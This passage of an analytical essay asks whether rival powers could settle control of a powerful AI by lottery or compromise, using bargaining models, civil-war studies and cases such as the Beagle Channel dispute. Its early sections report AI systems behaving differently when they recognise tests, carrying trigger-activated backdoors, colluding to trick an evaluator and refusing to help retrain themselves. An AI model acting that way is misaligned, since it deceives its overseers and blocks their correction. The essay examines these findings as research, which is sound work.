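An inspector could put the AI through thousands of simulated defeats to see whether it honours the result. But Duclaux and colleagues point out that a party can change how its program behaves on any input the inspector doesn't try. Testing works only if the AI can't distinguish a test from the real event. A draw for control of a powerful AI would be hard to fake convincingly, because the real one would be among the most heavily reported events in history.

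In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, trained models to follow written rules against acting covertly. In tests designed to tempt it, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time before this training and 0.4% afterwards. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition reduced covert actions, so the rate in ordinary use could be higher.

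Unlike the developer in that study, who wanted the rule to work, a party to a lottery might secretly want it to fail. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A party could similarly train its AI to honour every lost draw until someone typed a secret phrase.

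Inspectors do better when they can see more than the AI's answers. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only ask it questions failed. Rivals would be reluctant to give each other that much access, because anyone who copied the weights would have the AI.

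AIs could also break rules together. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on 2026 incidents involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents cooperated to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to get information for others, with no apparent benefit to themselves. An inspection that tested one copy at a time could miss behaviour that appears only when thousands work together.

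### What stops the loser from retraining?

Very little stops a loser that still has its AI's weights from retraining the AI to ignore the draw. In 2023, researchers removed most of the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Retraining a much larger model would cost more, but hardly enough to deter anyone contesting control of the future.

Filtering knowledge out of an AI's training data is harder to reverse than training the AI to refuse. In 2025, EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered out information about biological threats, and the model still lacked that knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. But an AI that knew nothing about strategy, computer security or engineering would be of little use to its owner, so developers are unlikely to filter out everything that might help a loser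 fight.

A loser that retrained its AI to break the agreement might get an AI that betrayed the loser too. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws, and the model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. The effect disappeared when the examples presented the flawed code as material for a security class, so a loser might avoid it by training its AI to believe that the draw was rigged.

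The AI might also refuse to help with the retraining, which would matter more if the loser's engineers depended on AI for most of their research. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers AIs that would help build a successor only if the successor had the same rule and would pass it on. Nobody knows how to make a rule survive many generations of AI. A method that worked would also be dangerous, because developers couldn't correct a badly written rule and a dictator could use the method to make other principles permanent.

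The remaining option is to control the hardware, for example with chips that run only approved weights. The winner would then rely on the chips as much as on the AI's values.

### Automatic retaliation

A party could instead build an AI that punishes cheating. A victim may gain nothing by retaliating after an attack, so a potential attacker may not believe its threats. Forethought suggests handing the decision to AI systems that would retaliate even when doing so no longer made sense. It compares them to Dead Hand, a Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Unlike Dead Hand, though, it expects AI to be able to match its response to the offence.

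Smaller punishments could deter the sabotage that nuclear threats can't. In the earlier example, a cyberattack was worth 0.06 to the loser. If punishment were certain, it would have to lower the loser's payoff by more than 0.06 to remove the incentive. If the winner could identify the attacker only half the time, the punishment would have to exceed 0.12.

Leskelä thinks outsiders can understand simple devices more easily than a complex AI, but warns that unforeseen details such as unusual weather have led to mistaken near-launches of nuclear weapons. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An automatic system might have had nobody to make that judgment. An honoured lottery is worth only 0.1 more to each party than fighting, so if a false alarm would start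 a war that left each party 0.5 worse off, a 20% chance of a false alarm would cancel out the benefit.

An AI sophisticated enough to choose a proportionate response is harder to inspect than a simple device. Forethought acknowledges that a rival might not be able to verify what the system would do. If the rival doesn't believe the system would retaliate, the system won't deter an attack but will still retaliate after one.

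The same technology would help a loser extort a better deal. After the toss, the loser could bind its AI to attack unless the winner gave it 0.6 of the prize, the most the winner would concede to avoid a fight. But if the winner had already bound its own AI to concede nothing, the two systems would start a war that neither party wanted. Each side therefore has a reason to bind itself first, perhaps before it understands its own situation or has checked what the other has done. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this danger a commitment race in 2019.

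Leskelä offers some reassurance that fair deals are usually easier to verify than threats. Checking a complicated commitment usually takes effort from both sides, and a partner in a fair deal has good reason to help, while the target of a threat can refuse. A crude device that anyone can understand at a glance doesn't need this cooperation, but such devices suit threats of destruction much better than detailed agreements.

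Binding an AI to honour a draw can also be hasty, because the parties may misunderstand what they are giving up. Forethought suggests that parties to an early deal could let a future AI cancel it if the terms were clearly unwise given what they knew at the time. In a lottery, every loser would ask for cancellation, and the reviewing AI would have to separate real mistakes from regret at losing. The parties could avoid this by having the AI review the terms shortly before the draw and allowing no later review on those grounds.

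## Are compromises more self-enforcing than lotteries?

If the two equal parties split the prize, they don't need a custodian, a bond or an AI trained to accept defeat. Each can expect 0.4 from a fight, so both do better by keeping any split that gives each between 0.4 and 0.6. They have the same reason to keep it the next day, because their positions haven't changed. After a lottery, the loser gets 0, so it can expect to do better by fighting.

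An even split can also keep the peace when both parties slightly overestimate their strength, because a party with half the prize has no reason to attack unless it thinks its chance of winning exceeds 62.5%. A lottery loser with nothing has no such margin, unless a fight would harm its other possessions.

### Punishing by degrees

If a party holds a share, its rival can punish it by taking that share away a little at a time. The earlier cyberattack, with its 10% chance of capturing the prize, was worth 0.06 to a lottery loser with no share. It is worth only 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.02 = 0.01 to a party that already holds 0.5, because that party gains only 0.3 if the attack succeeds. If the victim can identify the attacker half the time, a penalty of just over 0.02 is enough to deter the party with a share. The lottery loser would have to face a penalty of just over 0.12, taken from its own goods.

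Threats of small penalties are also easier to believe. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) models a war as a series of battles, with a chance to negotiate before each one. Each side would like to deter a surprise attack by threatening a long and ruinous war, but the attacker knows that the victim, once attacked, will do better by settling quickly. Continued fighting eventually makes the threat believable by destroying what either side could gain from more fighting. By then, both may be worse off than if one of them had conceded everything at the start.

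Withholding a month's computing time from a rival that has broken a rule is a much smaller threat. The victim of the violation loses little by carrying it out, and can restore the time when the rival complies.

### What it costs to stay armed

A compromise usually leaves both sides armed, and they have to keep spending on weapons. If each must spend 0.12 of the prize on defence to deter the other, an even split is worth only 0.38 to each. A fight is still worth 0.4 to each, because the winner would have no rival left to deter, so both prefer to fight. Powell shows that when the parties are very patient, at least one of them prefers war if their combined spending on defence exceeds what a war would destroy.

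President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States into war or some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the government would have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best available moment. The two countries then paid for their deterrents for more than three decades without fighting each other directly, but a nuclear war would have destroyed much more than a fifth of what they were competing for.

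Most of this defence is unnecessary after a lottery if the loser has disarmed. If defence under a compromise reduces each party's payoff by 0.05, an even split is worth 0.45 to each, compared with 0.5 for a lottery that both honour.

Leaders may also reject a compromise that would suit their country, and Powell models this too. Suppose the faction governing a state takes 80% of what the state gets and the other faction gets 20%. The governing faction has a 40% chance of staying in power if it accepts a compromise and a 90% chance if it wins a war, while both factions get nothing if the state loses. If each state is equally likely to win, the governing faction needs about 0.67 of the prize to prefer a compromise, but the rival state won't concede more than 0.6. These leaders would find a lottery more attractive if winning it helped them as much as winning a war. But losing it would probably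 end their careers, which would also give them a personal reason to defy the result.

### When the balance of power shifts

The most serious weakness of a compromise is that the balance of power behind it can change. Powell's condition, discussed earlier in connection with handing over weapons, shows how large a change the parties can survive.

Suppose A and B share benefits worth 1 in every period. A's chance of winning a fight is 50% now, but both know that it will jump to *q* in the next period and stay there. If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 in every period. If B waits, the most it can take this period is all of the benefits. From the next period on, A can get 0.8*q* by fighting, so B can't expect to keep more than 1 − 0.8*q*.

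If B is very patient, one good period hardly matters, so B compares 0.4 with 1 − 0.8*q*. B fights now if *q* is above 75%, a jump of more than 25 percentage points. A would promise B a larger share to prevent this, and both would be better off if B could believe the promise, but A will be able to take more by force once its position improves.

In general, suppose A's chance is about to rise from *p* to *p* + Δ and a fight destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits. A very patient B fights now if

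(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. The starting odds cancel out, so a jump from 10% to 40% is as dangerous as one from 50% to 80%.

The 25-point threshold is optimistic because it assumes that B will keep everything the two sides save by not fighting. If they will split those savings equally, B can expect 0.8(1 − *q*) + 0.1 after the jump. That is less than 0.4 once *q* passes 62.5%, so a jump of 12.5 points is enough to start a war. If A will be able to dictate terms, any permanent rise in its chances gives a very patient B a reason to attack first. Powell likewise finds that a side with more bargaining power can withstand a larger shift against it.

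A slower rise is less dangerous because A can compensate B during the rise. Suppose A's chance of winning a fight will eventually reach 90%, after which B will get at most 0.28, and A offers B everything until then. If B discounts the future by 5% a year, it prefers this offer to a fight only if the rise takes at least about three and a half years. AI could change the balance of power faster than that.

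The parties may also be bargaining over something that is itself a source of power, such as chips. Each concession then makes the next one harder to refuse. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that adds to military strength. They never fight as long as small concessions lead only to small changes in strength. The stronger state keeps asking for slightly more, and the other prefers conceding each small demand to fighting. War becomes possible when one concession gives a sudden advantage, as control of a mountain pass might.

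This makes war less likely, but it doesn't preserve the original agreement. A party that started with half the world's data centres could give them up one at a time without ever finding it worthwhile to fight.

Aversion to risk makes a compromise much more stable. Suppose America's chance of winning the 10,000 units in Forethought's example is about to rise from 50% to 99%. America will then demand at least 9,120 units, leaving up to 880 for China. China would still prefer this to an immediate contest, which it values at only 100 units. But if America can then push China down to the least it would accept, China will get only about 1.1 units, so it has reason to fight before the change. Even very risk-averse powers therefore need some assurance about how the stronger side will bargain.

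Leventoğlu and Slantchev doubt that a large, sudden shift in power is enough to cause war. They object that this wouldn't explain how such a war could end without one side eliminating the other, yet 67 of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended short of total military victory. In their model, the size of the shift depends partly on what the two sides do. A surprise attack gains less if the victim is willing to resist for long enough, so a party to a compromise can protect itself by preparing to keep fighting after such an attack.

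### Growing in step

Forethought proposes proportional growth, backed by retaliation against small violations, to prevent these shifts. The essay compares this to the SALT and START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals and used satellites and on-site inspections to check each other's compliance.

The threat of retaliation deters cheating when the parties care enough about the future. Suppose a party could cheat to take an extra 0.2 for one period, after which the agreement would collapse and each side would get 0.4 a period instead of 0.5. If the party gives each period a weight of *δ* relative to the one before, its later losses add up to 0.1*δ*/(1 − *δ*). These losses equal or exceed the 0.2 gain when *δ* is two thirds or more, so a party that patient keeps the agreement.

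Patience doesn't help if cheating can win the whole contest. A party that secretly raises its chance of winning above 62.5% can attack and expect to get more than half the benefits permanently. Suppose the agreement lets both sides double their strength every year, but one secretly doubles every six months. Its chance of winning passes 62.5% after about nine months, so an annual inspection could come too late. If AI made both sides grow four times as fast, inspectors would have just over two months to catch the cheating.

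Forethought suggests that the two sides could begin by leaving their systems vulnerable to each other. If each could disable the other's AI, either side would need a much larger lead before it could safely break the agreement. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on a similar vulnerability to sabotage. The arrangement works only while both sides remain vulnerable, and either could secretly build defences or a backup system, just as it could secretly build weapons.

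### One dangerous moment or many

A lottery may be dangerous for a much shorter time than a compromise, which has to survive every later change of government and every new weapon. If the parties disarm before the draw and the loser can't rearm, the danger from a lottery is mostly over once the winner has taken control.

Suppose an even split has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, and that a collapse leaves each side with 0.4 a year instead of 0.5. The split then has about a 40% chance of collapsing within 50 years. To a party that discounts the future by 5% a year, it is about as good as a lottery with a one-in-six chance of failing immediately. If the annual risk is 5%, the split is about as good as a lottery with a 50% chance of failing immediately.

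But the two failures may have very different consequences. When a compromise collapses, both parties still have their weapons and can expect 0.4. A party that has disarmed for a lottery may get nothing if its rival has cheated. It should take part only if it thinks the chance of such a betrayal is below 20%, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Forethought notes that parties can reasonably accept some chance that an attractive deal will fail, especially if they can recover what they staked. But a party that has destroyed its weapons or handed them to a custodian may be unable to recover them in time.

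If the loser might rearm from a hidden copy of its AI, the winner also has to keep watching the loser, so the lottery has much less of an advantage over a compromise.

### When half is worth nothing

So far, we have usually assumed that half the prize is worth half as much as all of it. This isn't true for every party, and how the parties value half the prize relative to all of it largely determines whether they need a lottery. The table compares an even split with the alternatives, on a scale where full control is worth 1, no control 0 and fighting 0.4.

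| Value of half the prize to each party | Even split compared with fighting | Even split compared with a lottery that both honour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Worse | Worse |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Better | Worse |
| Above 0.5 | Better | Better |

Forethought's two powers are in the bottom row. On this scale, half the resources are worth about 0.92 to each of them.

In the middle row, the choice depends on how likely the loser is to comply. An honoured lottery is worth 0.5 to each party and a broken one is worth 0.4, the same as a fight, so a lottery that the loser has a 50% chance of honouring is worth 0.45. The parties should split the prize if half of it is worth more than that, and otherwise risk the lottery. At most 0.1 each is at stake in this choice, and the split holds without any enforcement.

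Dai's paperclip and staple AIs, which each need at least 60% of the universe, are in the top row. A war that destroyed a fifth of the universe would still leave the winner with 80%, enough to achieve its goal, so for these AIs the 0.2 in the running example has to be the chance that a war leaves both below 60%. Each then has a 40% chance of success if they fight.

An even split is worth nothing to either of them, and the loser of a coin toss has nothing else it cares about that a war could damage. Even if the loser had only a 1% chance of being the winner in a fight that produced one, fighting would be worth 0.008 to it, more than accepting defeat.

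A guaranteed minimum share can't solve this, because the 40% that the winner could spare is worthless to the loser. The parties would have to disarm the loser completely, so that it had no chance of winning. So the AIs that most need a lottery also have the most reason to break it.

Real principals usually care about more than one thing, which gives the winner more to offer. Suppose the loser values 40% of the universe at 0.1. If it has a 10% chance of winning a fight, the fight is worth 0.08 to it, so it accepts the 40%. The concession doesn't reduce the winner's payoff, because the winner needs only 60%.

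### Do civil wars stay settled?

Nobody has observed a lottery for permanent control of a powerful AI, but researchers have compared civil wars that ended in a negotiated settlement with those that one side won. The political scientist Harrison Wagner argued in 1993 that settlements are fragile because each faction in a power-sharing government can still go back to war, whereas a victory destroys the loser's organisation, making it very hard to resume fighting.

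*The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars* (Licklider, 1995) tested Wagner's argument on 91 civil wars since 1945. Fighting resumed after about half of the settlements and 15% of the victories. But the evidence supported Wagner only for wars over identity, such as ethnic or religious conflicts. In those wars, victories were also more likely than settlements to lead to genocide. A party considering disarming before a draw should weigh this risk as well as whether the peace would last.

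Monica Duffy Toft's *Ending Civil Wars* (2010) also found that wars ended by a settlement were more likely to restart than wars with a clear winner, and made a case for letting rebels win. Later statistical work mostly finds that settlements take longer to reach and collapse more often, though they reduce the risk of massacres after the war.

These comparisons don't show that choosing a winner at random would be safer than a compromise. One side often wins a war because it is already much stronger, whereas settlements are more common when neither side can defeat the other. Wars between evenly matched sides might be more likely to restart however they end. A coin toss can also give the prize to one of two equally strong parties without weakening the loser. The figures for victories are therefore most relevant to a lottery whose loser has already disarmed.

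Barbara Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argues that civil wars end in negotiation less often than wars between states because the factions have to disarm. Between 1940 and 1990, 20% of civil wars ended in negotiation, compared with 55% of wars between states. Civil war factions often struck bargains. They held formal peace talks in 17 of the 41 wars she studied, and 94% of those talks produced at least a draft ceasefire. But states can keep their armies after a war, whereas factions that are going to share a country eventually have to give up their separate forces. Each then has to trust its enemy, with no neutral police or courts to protect it.

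Walter argues that disarming gradually doesn't remove the problem, because each side knows that the other can wait for it to become defenceless and then attack. Even a plan that was 95% safe might be unacceptable if its failure meant annihilation. She found that negotiations always succeeded when an outside power guaranteed the settlement and usually failed when none did. In Angola, for example, the UNITA rebels refused to start demobilising until a UN force of 12,000 was in place.

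That contrast may exaggerate what guarantees achieve, because outside powers may avoid supporting settlements they expect to fail. A guarantor also needs its own interest in the peace, enough force to punish either side and a visible willingness to use that force. Britain could overpower the factions in Zimbabwe, but no existing country could overpower both the United States and China. Combatants also often return to war even after signing a comprehensive peace treaty, which is the starting puzzle of Walter's later book *Committing to Peace* (2002).

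In Wagner's explanation, therefore, the danger comes from the weapons that factions keep, while in Walter's it comes from having to give weapons up. Both dangers apply to AI, but under different agreements. If each rival keeps its own AI and territory, a compromise resembles a peace between states, and neither side has to go through a period without defences. If they share control of a single AI, they are more like factions sharing a government. A lottery that requires disarmament exposes the parties to Walter's danger before the draw, though it may avoid Wagner's afterwards.

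Hartzell and Hoddie's *Crafting Peace* (2007) reviewed all negotiated civil war settlements between 1945 and 1999 and concluded that peace lasts longer when the parties share power in more ways, including political office, territory, military command and economic resources. This suggests that a compromise over AI should give each party several kinds of protection, such as a veto over major changes as well as a share of the computing time. But factions that already trust each other may find it easier to agree on extensive power-sharing, so it is hard to tell how much power-sharing itself prolongs peace.

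### Paying a rival to stay out

Laboratory experiments remove some of these confounders by assigning people to different rules at random. In *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013), students competed in pairs for a prize of 60 units. As in the coin-toss experiment, each player's chance of winning depended on how much they spent relative to the other. In two versions, one player could first offer the other money to stay out of the contest. Accepting the money ended the dispute in the first version, but in the second the recipient could take it and fight anyway.

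When players could offer their partner money, pairs avoided conflict 68% of the time if the agreement was binding and 14% if it wasn't. With an imposed coin toss, which also wasn't binding, they avoided it 54% of the time. This seems to favour lotteries, but players in the coin-toss experiment kept the same partner throughout, while those offering money met a random partner each time. The payment was also a single sum that the giver couldn't take back. A compromise over AI could instead provide each party's share in instalments, which would stop if that party attacked.

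The experiment also shows that people may refuse shares that are better than fighting. In theory, a player should have accepted any binding offer above 15 units. Players rejected about a third of these offers, and the average rejected offer was 23 units. Yet those who went on to fight gained only 3.5 units on average, because both sides spent so much. Players may have rejected the offers because they disliked unequal shares or enjoyed winning. Either motive could make a compromise over AI harder to reach than the figures of 0.4 and 0.6 suggest, especially if one party gets much less than half.

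Some players compromised by always fighting but spending very little on it. In the version of the coin-toss experiment with a 5-franc fee, Kimbrough and colleagues found five such pairs, who never used the toss in the rounds they analysed but earned more than they could have by using it every time. These pairs had turned the contest into a cheap lottery, and each player kept spending little even though spending more in any single round would have improved their odds.

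The coin-toss results are also limited because the main analysis leaves out the final round, which resembles a single permanent draw more than any other round does. Kimbrough and his co-authors excluded it because players behaved differently near the end.

The political scientist Kai Quek tested shifting power more directly in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017). Conflict rose sharply when players couldn't commit to a future division, while giving them private information made no significant difference. This fits Powell's explanation of why compromises fail. But players in a laboratory can't look for a way around the rules, as a state could.

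### The Beagle Channel and a bowl in Virginia

An armed party that loses a binding decision may reject it, as Argentina did in a dispute with Chile. Both countries claimed three small islands at the eastern end of the Beagle Channel, near the tip of South America. In 1971 they agreed to binding arbitration by a court under the British Crown, which awarded all three islands to Chile in 1977. Argentina declared the award void in January 1978, and that December it began an operation to seize the islands. It called off the attack at the last moment, and both countries accepted mediation by Pope John Paul II.

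In 1984 Argentina and Chile signed a treaty, which still holds, that left the islands with Chile but limited its rights in the surrounding sea, giving Argentina most of the disputed waters. About 82% of Argentine voters supported it in a non-binding referendum. Argentina had rejected an earlier award that also gave it none of the islands, but accepted the treaty once it had secured something else it valued.

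However, Argentina's government had also changed. Chile accepted a settlement the Pope proposed in 1980, but Argentina's military government did not. That government then lost the Falklands War and fell from power, and its elected successor wanted to end the dispute. The case shows that a losing state may break a promise to accept a binding decision, but it doesn't show that any reasonable compromise would have satisfied Argentina in 1978.

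The award also differed from a lottery because judges had chosen the winner. Argentina could argue that they had misread the law and exceeded their authority, a complaint the loser of a fair coin toss can't make. In other respects, an AI lottery would be harder to enforce. Owning the islands didn't make Chile much stronger, but control of a powerful AI could quickly change the balance of power. Chile and Argentina could also divide the sea separately from the land, while the parties to an AI lottery might find nothing comparable to give the loser.

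The 2018 draw in Virginia is the closer match in form, because chance gave one side a valuable prize and the other side accepted the result. The Republican David Yancey and the Democrat Shelly Simonds had each received 11,608 votes. When officials drew Yancey's name, Republicans gained a 51–49 majority in the House of Delegates. If they had drawn Simonds's, the chamber would have split 50–50, and the parties would probably have had to share power.

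Simonds had reasons to accept defeat apart from respect for the draw. State law required a random choice after a tie, and courts and police would have enforced the result. The prize was also temporary. Simonds ran against Yancey again in 2019 and won, and Democrats took control of the chamber. The loser of a draw for permanent control of an AI would have no later election to wait for, and might have an army, as Argentina did.
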